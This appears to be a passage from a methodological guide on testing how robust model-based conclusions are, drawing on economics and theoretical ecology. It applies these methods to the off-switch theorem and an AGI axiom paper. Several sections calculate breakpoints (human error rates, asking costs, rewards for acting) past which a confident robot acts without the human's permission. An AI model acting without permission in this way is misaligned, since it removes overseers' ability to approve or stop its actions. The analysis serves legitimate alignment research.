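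One of Pfleiderer's examples is a model in which DeAngelo and Stulz concluded that banks should finance themselves almost entirely by borrowing. Banks in the model can hold perfectly safe portfolios, so heavy borrowing never puts them at risk of failure. Pfleiderer proposes comparing a model's assumptions with what people already know about the world before applying its conclusions. A reader can see the problem with this model without an alternative model, because the assumption removes the danger that worries critics of bank borrowing.

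A false assumption doesn't by itself refute a conclusion, but Pfleiderer's remedy is about whether to rely on the conclusion. A policymaker can refuse to rely on the off-switch theorem for the toddler's self-driving car before anyone calculates a breakpoint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this limit themselves, so they did not write a chameleon. But a later author would be using the theorem as a chameleon if they cited it as proof that uncertain robots accept shutdown, then retreated to "it's a toy model" when challenged.

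### Using these practices without data

Specification curves also work well for theorems. For the off-switch game, an author could combine two beliefs about the hotel, three error rates for Alice and two penalties for asking. The table gives Rob's advantage from asking in each of the 12 cases.

| Rob's belief and the cost of asking | No errors | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60, free | 8.00 | 7.74 | 6.70 |
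| −40 to 60, costs 0.4 | 7.60 | 7.34 | 6.30 |
| −10 to 90, free | 0.50 | 0.09 | −1.55 |
| −10 to 90, costs 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −1.95 |

Asking is best in 9 of the 12 cases, but that share depends on which cases the author includes, as it does with sampled environments. The pattern is more useful than the share. In all three cases where asking isn't best, Rob is confident that Alice wants the hotel.

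The statistical tools do not carry over to these 12 numbers, which are exact and so have no sampling error for a significance test or a robustness radius to allow for. The pass rates from the reanalysis projects don't carry over either, because they describe what happened when people reanalysed particular published datasets and don't show how often a theorem still holds under a weaker assumption.

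The method that Dreber and colleagues used to detect missing failures also doesn't work for theorems. They knew how many placebo tests should fail by chance, but nobody knows how many relaxations of a theorem should fail. If a theorist tried ten relaxations and published only the three that worked, no statistical test would reveal the other seven. Readers can still compare the published relaxations with a full list of the assumptions and ask about any assumption that wasn't relaxed.

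Relaxation experiments that use simulations can borrow more from empirical work, because their results do contain random error. They may also require too much computing to repeat hundreds of times. Economists have this problem with structural models, which they fit to data by repeatedly simulating people's behaviour. *Robustness Checks in Structural Analysis*, by Catherine, Ebrahimian and colleagues, reports that robustness checks are much less common in this field because each one takes so much computing. It proposes estimating a fast approximation of how the model's parameters relate to the statistics used to fit it, and running the checks on that. An alignment researcher could approximate a computationally demanding simulation in a similar way, then rerun the full version near the apparent breakpoint, where a small error in the approximation could change the answer.

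Theorists could also copy the many-analyst design by each relaxing the same assumption without seeing the others' work. If they relaxed Alice's rationality, with Rob's belief fixed between −10 and 90, they might find breakpoints from 0.56% to 14.1%, depending on where they assumed her errors fall. When empirical analysts disagree this much, it can be hard to tell whose estimate is closest to the truth, but the theorists could trace their disagreement to the error patterns they assumed. Someone could then measure which decisions people actually get wrong.

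## What theoretical ecology learned from changing its models

Theoretical ecologists study how populations grow, compete and eat one another, using models that greatly simplify nature. They have often had to choose between formulas that fit the same data about equally well, and have found that some of their conclusions, but not all, depend on which formula they choose. As before, calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

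### Comparing models that simplify differently

Ecologists usually can't test whether a simplification matters by putting the missing detail back into the model. Levins (1966) explained why in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if someone did, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything. As Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis*, physicists can often use a well-confirmed theory to estimate how much error each simplification introduces, but population biologists have no such theory.

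Levins recommended studying the same question with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He called a result that the models agree on a "robust theorem", and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Economists later looked for this kind of agreement, called derivational robustness, in Krugman's model.

His main example is the claim that species evolve to live in a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose a plant has two types, one suited to wet conditions and one to dry. Each generation, a type's population is multiplied by 3 in the conditions that suit it and by 0.2 in the conditions that don't. Conditions are wet either 60% of the time or in 60% of places.

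- **If wet and dry patches lie side by side,** the growth factor of a population is the average over patches. A population of wet specialists multiplies by 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88 per generation, while one that always produces half of each type multiplies by only 1.6.
- **If wet and dry generations follow one another,** the growth factors multiply, so one bad generation does lasting damage. The wet specialists then average 3^0.6 × 0.2^0.4 = 1.02 per generation, and the mixed population still has 1.6.

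Variety is better when conditions change over time, and specializing is better when they vary only from place to place. Levins reached this conclusion with a model of a few distinct environments, in which every type has a tolerance curve of the same shape. He then derived it again with a continuous range of environments and no fixed shape for the curve. Neither model included genetics, so he added a third with one gene that has two variants. It supported the conclusion, but only when the environment varied enough.

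Levins also gave an example of a theorem he called "fragile", and his short discussion of it already amounts to a fragility statement. The theorem is that species with a high potential growth rate r have smaller average populations. He traced it to an unintended side effect of the standard growth equation, in which a high r also makes an overcrowded population shrink faster. He added that extra deaths from predation can reverse the result. For example, if the environment can support 1,000 animals and an outside predator removes 10% of the population per unit of time, a population with an r of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with an r of 0.5 settles at 800.

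### The Volterra principle

The best-known robust theorem in ecology began with fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and the share of predators in the catch rose. When fishing resumed after the war, the share fell again. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model of two populations, V prey and P predators:

change in prey = rV − aVP

change in predators = baVP − mP

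Here r is the prey's growth rate, a is how efficiently predators catch prey, b is how many new predators result from each prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. The average populations are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, a ratio of rb/m predators per prey animal.

Fishing, or a poison that kills both species, lowers r and raises m. Both changes raise the abundance of prey relative to predators. This effect of a general poison is called the *Volterra principle*. In this model, the poison also raises the absolute number of prey, because it removes predators that would have eaten them. A farmer who sprays a field to get rid of a pest could therefore end up with more of it.

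Weisberg checks whether the principle still holds after two changes to the model. The first slows the prey's growth as their population approaches the *carrying capacity* K, the largest population that the environment can support. The second also limits how many prey each predator can eat. In the following table, r is 1, a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and m is 0.5, and the poison lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. K is 2,000, and a predator can eat at most 10 prey per unit of time.

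| Model | Before the poison | After the poison | Predators per 100 prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's original | 100 predators, 500 prey | 80 predators, 700 prey | 20.0, then 11.4 |
| With a carrying capacity | 75 predators, 500 prey | 52 predators, 700 prey | 15.0, then 7.4 |
| With a carrying capacity and a feeding limit | 91 predators, 693 prey | 55 predators, 1,204 prey | 13.1, then 4.5 |

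The principle holds in all three models, although other features of the original do not. Weisberg notes that even a slight limit on prey growth stops the endless cycles. So an author can't call a whole model robust or fragile, because the same change may leave one conclusion intact and overturn another.

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) extend the comparison to two simulations that track individual animals instead of population totals. They distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has *parameter robustness* if it holds when the numbers in the equations change, *structural robustness* if it holds when causes, such as a carrying capacity, are added or removed, and *representational robustness* if it holds when the mathematical framework changes, such as from equations to simulations of individual animals. They argue that the Volterra principle has all three.

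Most of the relaxations of the off-switch game described earlier test the first two kinds. Changing Alice's error rate changes a parameter, and adding a cost of asking changes the structure. A test of representational robustness might replace the formula for Δ with a simulation of a learning robot that never calculates an expected value. But agreement among models is only as credible as the family from which they come, as Houkes and Vaesen point out in *Robust!*

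### Replacing several models with one theorem

A single proof may cover several models that yield the same result. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, found one for the Volterra principle. He leaves two functions, f and p, unspecified. When there are x prey, they grow at a rate r · f(x) per head, and each predator eats p(x). For simplicity, he chooses the population units so that p(x) is also the predators' birth rate.

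The predators' numbers are steady when their births balance their deaths, which means p(x) = m. The prey's numbers are steady when growth balances what the predators eat. Combining the two conditions gives

predators per prey animal = r · f(x) / m

The poison raises the death rate m, so the predators need more food to sustain themselves. If p rises with x, this requires more prey. If f never rises with x, more prey can't speed up growth per head. The poison also lowers r. The changes in r and m always lower the ratio, and any change in f lowers it further, so the exact formulas for f and p don't matter.

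The proof shows that the earlier models agreed because, in each of them, the prey's growth rate per head never rises with prey numbers and the predators' feeding rate always does. Turner and Tadepalli made a similar advance when they found that retargetability could explain the power-seeking results for many kinds of agent. Räz suggests looking for a general theorem whenever several models in the same framework give the same formal result through similar derivations. He doesn't expect this to work across frameworks, and his proof doesn't cover the simulations of individual animals, which use a different framework.

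A general proof also makes it easier to find where the result fails. Weisberg and Reisman stated the principle for any system in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz objects that this condition does not restrict f. In a small population, growth per head might rise as the population grows, for example because larger groups spot danger sooner. The poison could then raise the ratio of predators to prey.

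Räz's analysis of this failure compares the slopes of f and p, but it should compare their proportional changes, because those determine how the ratio changes. This matters for his claim that the principle can fail at a stable equilibrium, one to which the populations return after a small disturbance. The equilibrium is stable if x · f(x)/p(x) falls as x rises. The number of predators is r times this quantity, so if p rises with x, a small dose of poison at a stable equilibrium always leaves fewer predators and more prey.

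The principle can still fail if the dose is large. In Volterra's original model, the poison raised the number of prey from 500 to 700. Suppose the prey's growth per head is twice as high at 700 as at 500, though near each value it falls slightly as prey numbers rise. Both equilibria are then stable, but the number of predators rises from 100 to 160, and the ratio rises from 20 to about 23 predators per 100 prey. Räz is therefore right that Weisberg and Reisman's wording is too broad, but the counterexample requires a large dose and an unusual growth curve.

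Räz also notes that a population's equilibrium is not always its average. In the third model in the table, the populations settle at an equilibrium if the carrying capacity is 2,000, but above about 2,950 they cycle before the poison is applied. The calculation then gives the point the populations cycle around, and applying the principle to their averages requires a further argument.

### Three feeding curves that look alike

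Levins preferred models that assume only the general shape of a curve, such as whether it rises or which way it bends. This is enough for the Volterra principle, but not for some other questions. Fussmann and Blasius (2005) showed this in *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure*, which examines what happens when the prey's food supply increases. In many models, this enrichment makes the predator and prey populations swing so widely that both risk extinction, which ecologists call the *paradox of enrichment*.

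Their model is

change in prey = rx(1 − x/K) − f(x)y

change in predators = f(x)y − my

where x is the density of prey, y is the density of predators, r is 1 and m is 0.1. A richer food supply means a larger K. The function f(x) is the feeding curve, which gives the amount that each predator eats when the prey density is x. Fussmann and Blasius used three formulas for it:

- **Holling:** f(x) = 3.05x / (1 + 2.68x)
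- **Ivlev:** f(x) = 1 − exp(−2x)
- **Hyperbolic tangent:** f(x) = 0.99 tanh(1.48x)

The Holling formula follows from the time that predators spend searching for prey and handling it, and the Ivlev formula follows from a limit on digestion. The tangent formula has no biological basis but has a convenient shape. As Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models*, all three start at zero and rise smoothly, more and more slowly, until they level off. The numbers in the Holling and tangent formulas come from fitting those formulas to the Ivlev curve for prey densities from 0 to 4.

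| Prey density | Holling | Ivlev | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The curves never differ by more than about 0.11, and few sets of field data would be precise enough to tell them apart. Yet they give very different answers about enrichment. The equilibrium loses its stability when K reaches the following threshold, where x is the equilibrium density of prey and f′ is the slope of the feeding curve there:

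K = x + 1 / (1/x − f′(x)/f(x))

The next table gives the thresholds and, for comparison, shows what happens to the same three models when a poison lowers r to 0.95 and raises m to 0.15, with K set to 0.4 so that all three are stable.

| Feeding curve | K at which the equilibrium becomes unstable | Fall in predators per prey animal after the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Holling | 0.45 | 40% |
| Ivlev | 1.07 | 42% |
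| Hyperbolic tangent | 10.1 | 43% |

The largest threshold is about 23 times the smallest. At a K of 0.8, the populations cycle indefinitely in the model with the Holling curve but settle down in the one with the Ivlev curve. This is *structural sensitivity*, a large change in a model's behaviour caused by a small change in the form of its equations. The results for the poison, however, match almost to the percentage point across all three curves. In the tangent model, the populations can either settle down or cycle over some range of K below the threshold, depending on where they start.

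Trying different numbers in one formula would not have revealed the problem. An ecologist who varied the two constants in the Holling curve by a few per cent would have seen the threshold move only slightly, and might have reported a robust result. But a result that survives small changes to a formula's parameters may not survive a change of formula. Similarly, an alignment theorist who assumes the logistic rule for human error and varies only its noise parameter β learns nothing about humans whose mistakes follow another pattern.

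The problem also appears in other models. Wyse and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different equation for the predators and found thresholds of 5.55, 12.09 and 26.36. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation under varying functional response parametrizations* (2025) blends the Holling and Ivlev formulas, using a parameter that runs from 0 for pure Holling to 1 for pure Ivlev, and finds that the thresholds shift as the blend changes. An alignment theorist could likewise blend two formulas to turn the choice between them into a relaxation, then vary the parameter to look for the breakpoint.

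### Fitting the part of the curve that matters

The three curves look nearly identical over the range of prey densities from 0 to 4, but the equilibrium lies at the very bottom of that range, between 0.036 and 0.068. There the differences are small in absolute terms but large in proportion. At a density of 0.1, a predator with the Holling curve eats 65% more than one with the tangent curve. The threshold also depends on how sharply the curve bends at the equilibrium, and a good fit at high densities gives no information about that.

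Wyse and colleagues tested this explanation by refitting the Ivlev and tangent formulas to the Holling curve, using only densities from 0 to 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.45 for Holling, 0.46 for Ivlev and 0.77 for the tangent. The largest is now only 1.7 times the smallest. They conclude that prey densities around the equilibrium matter most when choosing a feeding curve.

The practical advice is to find out which part of a function a conclusion depends on and measure that part carefully. An overall measure of fit can hide the differences that matter. An overall error rate has the same weakness in the off-switch game, because Rob's breakpoint depends on which proposals Alice misjudges. The most useful data would be on how often people reject proposals that would benefit them greatly, because those mistakes most reduce the value of asking. More observations of trivial decisions would make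 the average error rate more precise without showing whether Rob should ask.

### Adding noise

Weather and disease constantly disturb real populations, so they don't follow smooth equations. Barraquand (2022), in *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, added strong random variation to the growth rates of both species in Fussmann and Blasius's model and kept its three feeding curves. The three versions of the model then behaved almost the same. In each, the populations fluctuated widely, and the fluctuations grew smoothly as K increased.

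This is because populations can take a long time to settle down even when their equilibrium is stable. When K is 0.5, the equilibrium is stable in the Ivlev model and unstable in the Holling model. But in the Ivlev model, a small disturbance takes about 23 units of time to shrink by half, slightly longer than a full cycle of the two populations. New disturbances arrive well before the old ones have died away, so the populations keep cycling, and an observer would have trouble telling them from populations in the Holling model.

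Whether a model looks structurally sensitive therefore depends on the question being asked. The three curves lead to different predictions about whether undisturbed populations would eventually settle down, but largely similar ones about how much disturbed populations fluctuate, which is usually what a conservationist needs to know. Barraquand recommends adding noise when a model without it turns out to be sensitive, but warns that other models might stay sensitive even then. Wyse and colleagues added noise only to the feeding curve and found that this reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it.

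The off-switch game also has one conclusion that changes abruptly and one that changes gradually. When Rob is confident that Alice wants the hotel, his best choice changes from asking to booking as soon as her error rate passes the breakpoint. But just past the breakpoint, the two options are worth almost the same, so if his belief is accurate, the change makes little difference to Alice. A paper should report both the choice and the payoff, because the result looks fragile if only the choice is reported and robust if only the payoff is. Where a single failure to ask could do irreversible harm, as Neth fears, the choice matters more than the average payoff.

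Barraquand's paper is also a good model for reporting such tests. It lists every parameter, including the size of the simulation's time steps, and links to the code. One appendix repeats the analysis with weaker noise, and another moves the noise to other parts of the model. Barraquand reports that the result holds less well in some of these variants, and that the three curves look slightly less alike when the noise affects how quickly predators become full. He acknowledges that a simulation's outcome can depend on how someone programmed it, and credits another researcher, Hannes Erbis, with independently replicating some of the results.

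Published code can also settle what an author meant when a formula contains a misprint. The preprint by Wyse and colleagues omits the minus sign from the Ivlev formula, and anyone who copied it would simulate predators with a negative feeding rate.

### Checking against living populations

Ecologists can sometimes settle a disagreement between models by looking at real populations. *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* summarizes laboratory and field tests of enrichment. Extra nutrients destabilize some predator and prey populations, mostly in uniform environments such as a chemostat (a laboratory vessel with a steady flow of nutrients), but usually not in more varied environments.

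This evidence limits where the paradox of enrichment applies, but doesn't show which assumption fails elsewhere. The paradox disappears if the feeding curve also depends on the number of predators, but some other changes to the model remove it too. A population that stays stable after enrichment is consistent with any of these changes.

Alignment theorists can make some of the same checks. They can measure how often people wrongly reject or approve a proposal, just as ecologists measure how much predators eat, and they can test whether existing AI systems defer. But some theorems are about systems much more capable than any that exist, and theorists have no equivalent of a chemostat or a fishing record for these. They therefore have less evidence for choosing between two plausible formulas, so they have more reason to report what happens under both.

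## Writing the robustness section and limiting its claims

If a theorem gives the same answer under two plausible formulas, its author also has to decide what that agreement shows. Levins thought it could reveal a truth about nature. Other philosophers and biologists disagreed, and their dispute bears on how much an author may claim in a robustness section. As before, calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

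### What agreement among models supports

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models may agree only because they share something that need not be true of the world. In Weisberg's summary, they charge that robustness analysis is a "nonempirical form of confirmation". Suppose an author shows that Rob should ask Alice at every error rate from 0 to 1%. The result applies to the real Alice only if her error rate lies in that range, and testing ten more rates within the range doesn't make that more likely. In their handbook chapter *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) make the same point about models of segregation in cities. They add Orzack and Sober's observation that competing models are never logically independent. If Alice errs 1% of the time, she doesn't err 2% of the time, so the two models can't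 count as independent evidence.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, accept that comparing models produces no new evidence about the world. They claim only that if a result survives when one false assumption replaces another, as with Krugman's model, it is less likely to come from the first assumption. The theorist can then be more confident that the result comes from the assumptions she has reason to believe.

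This works only if the believable assumptions are at least roughly realistic and there is no prior reason to think the old and new false assumptions distort the result in the same way. The fixed error rate and the logistic rule for Alice's mistakes only partly meet the second condition, because under both she is as likely to approve an action worth −5 as to reject one worth 5. A conclusion that holds under both rules might still depend on that symmetry.

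In *Buyer beware*, Alexandrova and Odenbaugh (2011) consider robustness analysis a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They point out that some false assumptions always remain. In a model of how forests change, for instance, the ecologist Horn checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but left other false assumptions in place. They also argue that variants of a model are usually built with the same tools and so share many assumptions.

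Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that every model has some false assumptions. If one falsehood disqualified a model, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant couldn't represent gravity at all. On shared assumptions, they answer that many researchers test a theorem, and that rivals have an incentive to find the assumption that breaks it. But they concede that checking one false assumption while others remain isn't enough to make a theorem credible, and that no number of variants will help if a field never questions some core assumption.

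These concessions matter more in alignment theory than in economics. Economists can observe firms and workers, but nobody can yet observe the advanced systems that some alignment theorems describe. The believable core of the off-switch game is a robot that chooses by estimating what is best for a human. Turner objected to his own theorems because trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Until someone has evidence for the core, passing a robustness check shows that the result holds under a wider range of assumptions, but it doesn't make the conclusion more likely to be true of real machines.

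Robustness analysis can show whether evidence for one of a model's results also supports another. *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (Lehtinen, 2015) gives an example from climate science. Some models reproduced past global temperatures correctly, but their Arctic sea ice melted too slowly in summer. Nobody can test their forecasts of future warming directly. If modellers show that the forecast depends on the same assumptions as the correct past temperatures, and that other assumptions caused the error about ice, the temperature record supports the forecast more strongly. If the forecast depended on the assumptions behind the error, the same analysis would count against it. A researcher could likewise test another prediction of the off-switch game, such as whether existing assistants ask more readily when they are less sure that an action is wanted.

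Schupbach's account in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* is easier to turn into advice. As Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen summarize it, a check is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation of the result. For example, the Volterra principle still holds in models with a carrying capacity, so it doesn't come from the unrealistic assumption that prey can multiply without limit. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the checks are done on models. Even so, authors can use it to ask before each check which explanation they could rule out if the result still held.

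The proof of Theorem 1 holds for any belief Rob might have, so the result doesn't depend on his belief following a bell curve. But when he is confident that Alice wants the hotel, he defers only because she is perfect, and an error rate of 2% is enough to make him stop.

An author should therefore claim robustness only to changes in the assumptions that the checks varied, within the range tested, and should name the assumptions that every variant shared. Turner and Tadepalli could say that their result does not require optimal behaviour, but not that it is robust in general, because every version of the power-seeking theorems gives equal weight to all permutations of the rewards.

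### A model section for the off-switch theorem

A robustness section for Theorem 1 could open like this:

> Theorem 1 states that deferring is the robot's only best choice if the human never errs and the robot is unsure of the sign of U. The table shows what happens when we weaken six assumptions, one at a time. G is the robot's expected gain from good outcomes, and L is its expected loss from bad ones. We give breakpoints for an *unsure* robot, which believes the action is worth between −40 and 60, and a *confident* robot, which believes it is worth between −10 and 90.

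| Assumption | Weaker version | Status | Breakpoint or counterexample | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human knows U | The robot has relevant information that she lacks | Refuted by Garber and colleagues | In their file example, always asking is worth 1, and asking only about modern code is worth 1.75 | Let the robot tell her which code it wrote; always asking is then worth 2 |
| The human knows U | She lacks information, but the robot has none that she lacks | Proved by Garber and colleagues: always deferring is still optimal | None | None needed |
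| The human never errs | She errs at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake | Holds up to a breakpoint | min(G, L)/(G + L), which is 30.8% for the unsure robot and 1.2% for the confident one | A bonus for asking, if designers can limit her error rate and the stakes |
| The human never errs | Only her average error rate is known | Holds up to a breakpoint | 15.3% unsure, 0.56% confident | Measure which decisions she gets wrong |
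| The robot wants only what she wants | It also gains b whenever it carries out the action | Holds up to a breakpoint | b = L/Pr(U < 0), which is 20 unsure, 5 confident | Pay the robot b when she rejects the action too |
| Asking is free | It reduces the payoff by c | Holds up to a breakpoint | c = min(G, L), which is 8 unsure, 0.5 confident | A bonus of c for asking |
| The robot maximizes expected utility | It only respects dominance | Deferring is still a best choice, but not always the only one | A robot that judges options by their worst outcome is indifferent between asking and switching off | None known |
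| There is one round | There are many rounds | Unknown | Freedman and Gleave's example also lets the robot ignore her answer | In that example, a third answer, "wait" |

The row about what the robot wants is new. The earlier relaxations of the human's error rate all assumed that Rob cares only about Alice's utility, so a reader following the rule above would ask about that assumption next. Suppose Rob also gains b for every booking he completes. Asking spares Alice an expected loss of L, but Rob gives up b whenever she says no. A rational Alice says no with probability Pr(U < 0), so Rob asks if b is at most L / Pr(U < 0). This ratio is the average harm a bad booking would do, which is 20 for the unsure robot and 5 for the confident one.

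The last column matters because a repair usually adds a new assumption. For example, letting the robot describe its code restores the case for always asking, but only if the description is accurate and the human understands it.

Below the table, the author should report violations that are harmless separately but not together, and list what the table leaves out:

> Each breakpoint applies when only one assumption is violated. For the confident robot, an error rate of 0.6%, a loss of 0.2 from asking and an extra reward of 2 for acting are each less than half the relevant breakpoint, but with all three together, the robot does better to act without asking. Our breakpoints also assume that the robot knows how often the human errs, that her decision takes effect once the robot has deferred, and that there is only one human. We have not tested these assumptions.

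The result fails under the three violations together because they all reduce the same advantage. The confident robot's advantage from asking a perfect human is 0.5. Errors at 0.6% reduce it by 0.25, the cost by 0.2, and the extra reward by 0.21, since Alice would reject about 10.5% of proposals. The total reduction is 0.66, which is more than the original advantage.

The section should then state its most important finding in a sentence that someone can quote without the table:

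> A robot that believes an action is worth between −10 and 90 does better to act without permission than to ask if it expects the human to err at a fixed rate above 1.2%.

This is a fragility statement because it gives the size of the violation and what the robot then does, neither of which is included in "The result is sensitive to human error."

Many readers see only the abstract, so it should make the same claim:

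> If a human never errs, a robot unsure whether an action would help her does best to let her decide. But a robot confident that the action would help may act without asking if it expects her to err more than 1.2% of the time.

The unsure robot has an incentive to defer at human error rates up to 30.8%, but the confident robot does not at 2%. A reader told only that "the incentive to defer is robust to human error" could easily apply the claim to the confident robot as well.

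### Choosing what to put first

Readers can miss the most important row in a full table. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) is a set of guided activities to help machine-learning researchers find and report the limitations of their work. Smith and colleagues revised the activities as they interviewed or surveyed 30 researchers. In the final version, researchers list the limitations on a worksheet, consider what they could have done differently, and work out what each audience needs to know about each limitation.

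Lack of robustness is one of the guide's seven types of limitation. To find it, authors ask how sensitive their results are to "minor violations of assumptions", including small changes to the mathematical model, which is close to asking for a breakpoint. The study's one specialist in learning theory defined a limitation more bluntly: when the assumptions are removed, "your stuff doesn't work anymore". By that definition, the confident and unsure robots have the same limitation, because both theorems assume a perfect human. Asking about minor violations, as the guide suggests, would show the difference between them.

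Several participants didn't know which limitations to put first when space was short. One suggested starting with those whose effects would be most severe, and another said that researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity. Smith and colleagues left that judgement to authors. For a theorem, an author can judge severity by how the likely violation compares with the breakpoint and by what the system does past it. If people wrongly answer 5% of such proposals, that rate is about a sixth of the unsure robot's breakpoint but about four times the confident robot's, and past its breakpoint the confident robot acts without permission. A robot with private information comes first in the table because it may stop asking about some actions even if nobody makes a mistake.

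A designer needs the breakpoints in measurable units, such as wrong answers per hundred proposals. Another theorist may care more about the last row, which gives an open problem and the reason the existing counterexample doesn't solve it.

The evidence that the guide helps is thin. Only four researchers used the near-final version on their own unpublished papers, and all came from the team's institutions or were close collaborators. All four said they felt better prepared to write about their work's limitations, but the study did not test whether they wrote better sections. Only one participant was a learning theorist, so the study also provides little evidence about what theorists need.

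### Signs of a token section

Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between three ways of writing about limitations. In a confession, the author asks forgiveness for a flaw. In a dismissal, the author mentions a flaw but calls it unimportant. In a reflection, the author works out how the flaw affects the findings. "We assume a rational human, which is admittedly unrealistic" is a confession, and "We assume a rational human, as is standard" is a dismissal. Neither sentence helps a reader predict what Rob will do when Alice errs.

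"Future work may relax this assumption" postpones the question of robustness. The sentence is true of every assumption in every paper, and readers can't tell from it whether the author tried to relax the assumption and failed, expects the theorem to hold without it, or never looked. It is more useful to report what is known: "We do not know whether the theorem holds for more than one round. The published counterexample also lets the robot ignore the human, and we could not find one that doesn't." An author can leave the question open, but should say what makes it hard.

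A check that could not have failed is not evidence of robustness. For example, an author could simulate the off-switch game with bell-shaped, flat and triangular beliefs, always with a perfect human, and report that Rob deferred in every run. The proof already guarantees this for any belief that gives some probability to both signs, so the simulation can only reveal a programming mistake. If the proof never uses an assumption, such as the correct prior, the author should delete it from the theorem's statement instead of reporting a passed check.

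Theorists can't entirely avoid choosing relaxations after seeing the results, because they often find the right weaker condition by trying several until a proof works. The proof is equally valid however they found it, but readers may mistake the conditions for which a proof worked for a fair sample of what might go wrong. As with the range of violations in a simulation, an author can prevent this by listing the planned relaxations in advance, then reporting what happened to each and marking any added later.

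Failed relaxations should be reported because they are often more informative than successful ones. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen describe an example from models of how scientists share their findings. When Borg and others could not reproduce an earlier result in a model built on a different framework, they identified the assumptions responsible, which clarified the kinds of research the result applied to.

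### An appendix of alternative axioms

A robustness section can avoid the obvious signs of weakness and still test very little. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by nine axioms. An agent meets them relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a scoring rule from 0 to 1, and a budget of computing time and other resources. One axiom, breadth, requires the agent to reach a certain score on all but a permitted share of the tasks. Majumdar argues that no system is generally intelligent in an absolute sense, that a tiny change in the task distribution can make a system no longer generally intelligent, and that no program can reliably certify that a system is. Majumdar also concludes that alignment guarantees hold only for a particular task distribution.

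In an appendix, Majumdar replaces the axioms on adaptivity, transfer and robustness, and concludes that the results don't depend on "a narrow or idiosyncratic choice of axioms". Majumdar states each replacement as a formula and names theorems that are supposed to still hold, which is more than many papers do.

The proofs make little use of the axioms that the appendix replaces. The theorem about changes in the mix of tasks uses only the breadth axiom, which the appendix keeps. The theorem about transfer, which bounds the gap between an agent's measured and true performance, uses none of the nine axioms. Replacing axioms other than breadth therefore could not have made either theorem fail.

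Two of the replacements also have problems of their own:

- **Transfer.** The original axiom requires earlier experience to improve the agent's average score. The new one requires only that the improvement be no larger than some constant. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every agent meets it with a constant of 1. The appendix then cites this bound as the reason why transfer remains bounded, which assumes what it is meant to support.
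- **Adaptivity.** The original requires the agent to be competent after some practice. The new one requires it to do at least as well on average after practice as before, and Majumdar calls this "strictly weaker". If zero practice counts, every agent meets it. If not, an agent that scores 0.95 before practice and 0.90 after any amount of it meets the original with a threshold of 0.8, but fails the replacement. The new axiom is then different from the old one, not weaker.

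The appendix never varies the quantities that the theorems depend on. The abstract says that "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the mix of tasks can invalidate AGI, but the theorem only covers changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose the axiom of breadth lets an agent fail on 5% of tasks, and it actually fails on 2%. Its failure rate can exceed 5% only if more than 3% of the probability moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. The breakpoint is therefore the permitted failure rate minus the actual one, so an arbitrarily small change is enough only for an agent already at the limit.

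The robustness theorem has a similar gap. It states that an agent breaks the robustness requirement if a disturbance lowers its scores too much on any nonzero share of tasks. But the requirement permits failure on some share of tasks. If that share is 5% and the disturbance causes failure on 1%, the agent still meets the requirement. The last step of the proof works only if the permitted share is zero.

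The most consequential omission concerns the budget. The certification result relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within fixed limits. If there are finitely many tasks, every run has to finish within a fixed number of steps, and all the probabilities and thresholds are simple fractions, a checker could run the agent on every task and calculate whether it meets the axioms. This would be a decision procedure, though it might take impossibly long in practice. With infinitely many tasks the question may still be undecidable, but showing that takes a further argument.

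Rice's theorem also requires that some agents have the property and others lack it. Changing the axioms could break this requirement, for instance if no agent can satisfy them all. The appendix argues that the new definitions still depend only on an agent's behaviour, but does not check that any agent satisfies them. A better appendix would have varied the permitted failure rates and the budget, and reported where each theorem stops holding.

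### Questions for a referee

A referee with an afternoon to spend on a paper could ask the following:

1. Does the list of assumptions include those hidden in the definitions and the choice of model?
2. For each relaxation, which step of the proof could it have broken?
3. How large a violation breaks the conclusion, and is there any evidence of how large real violations are?
4. What does the system do past the breakpoint?
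5. Which assumptions do all the variants share, and did the author vary any of them together?
6. Which relaxations did the author try and leave out, and which did the author choose after seeing the results?
7. Does the abstract claim more than the table supports?

The second question would have exposed most of the problems in Majumdar's appendix, because answering it requires reading the proofs alongside the variants.

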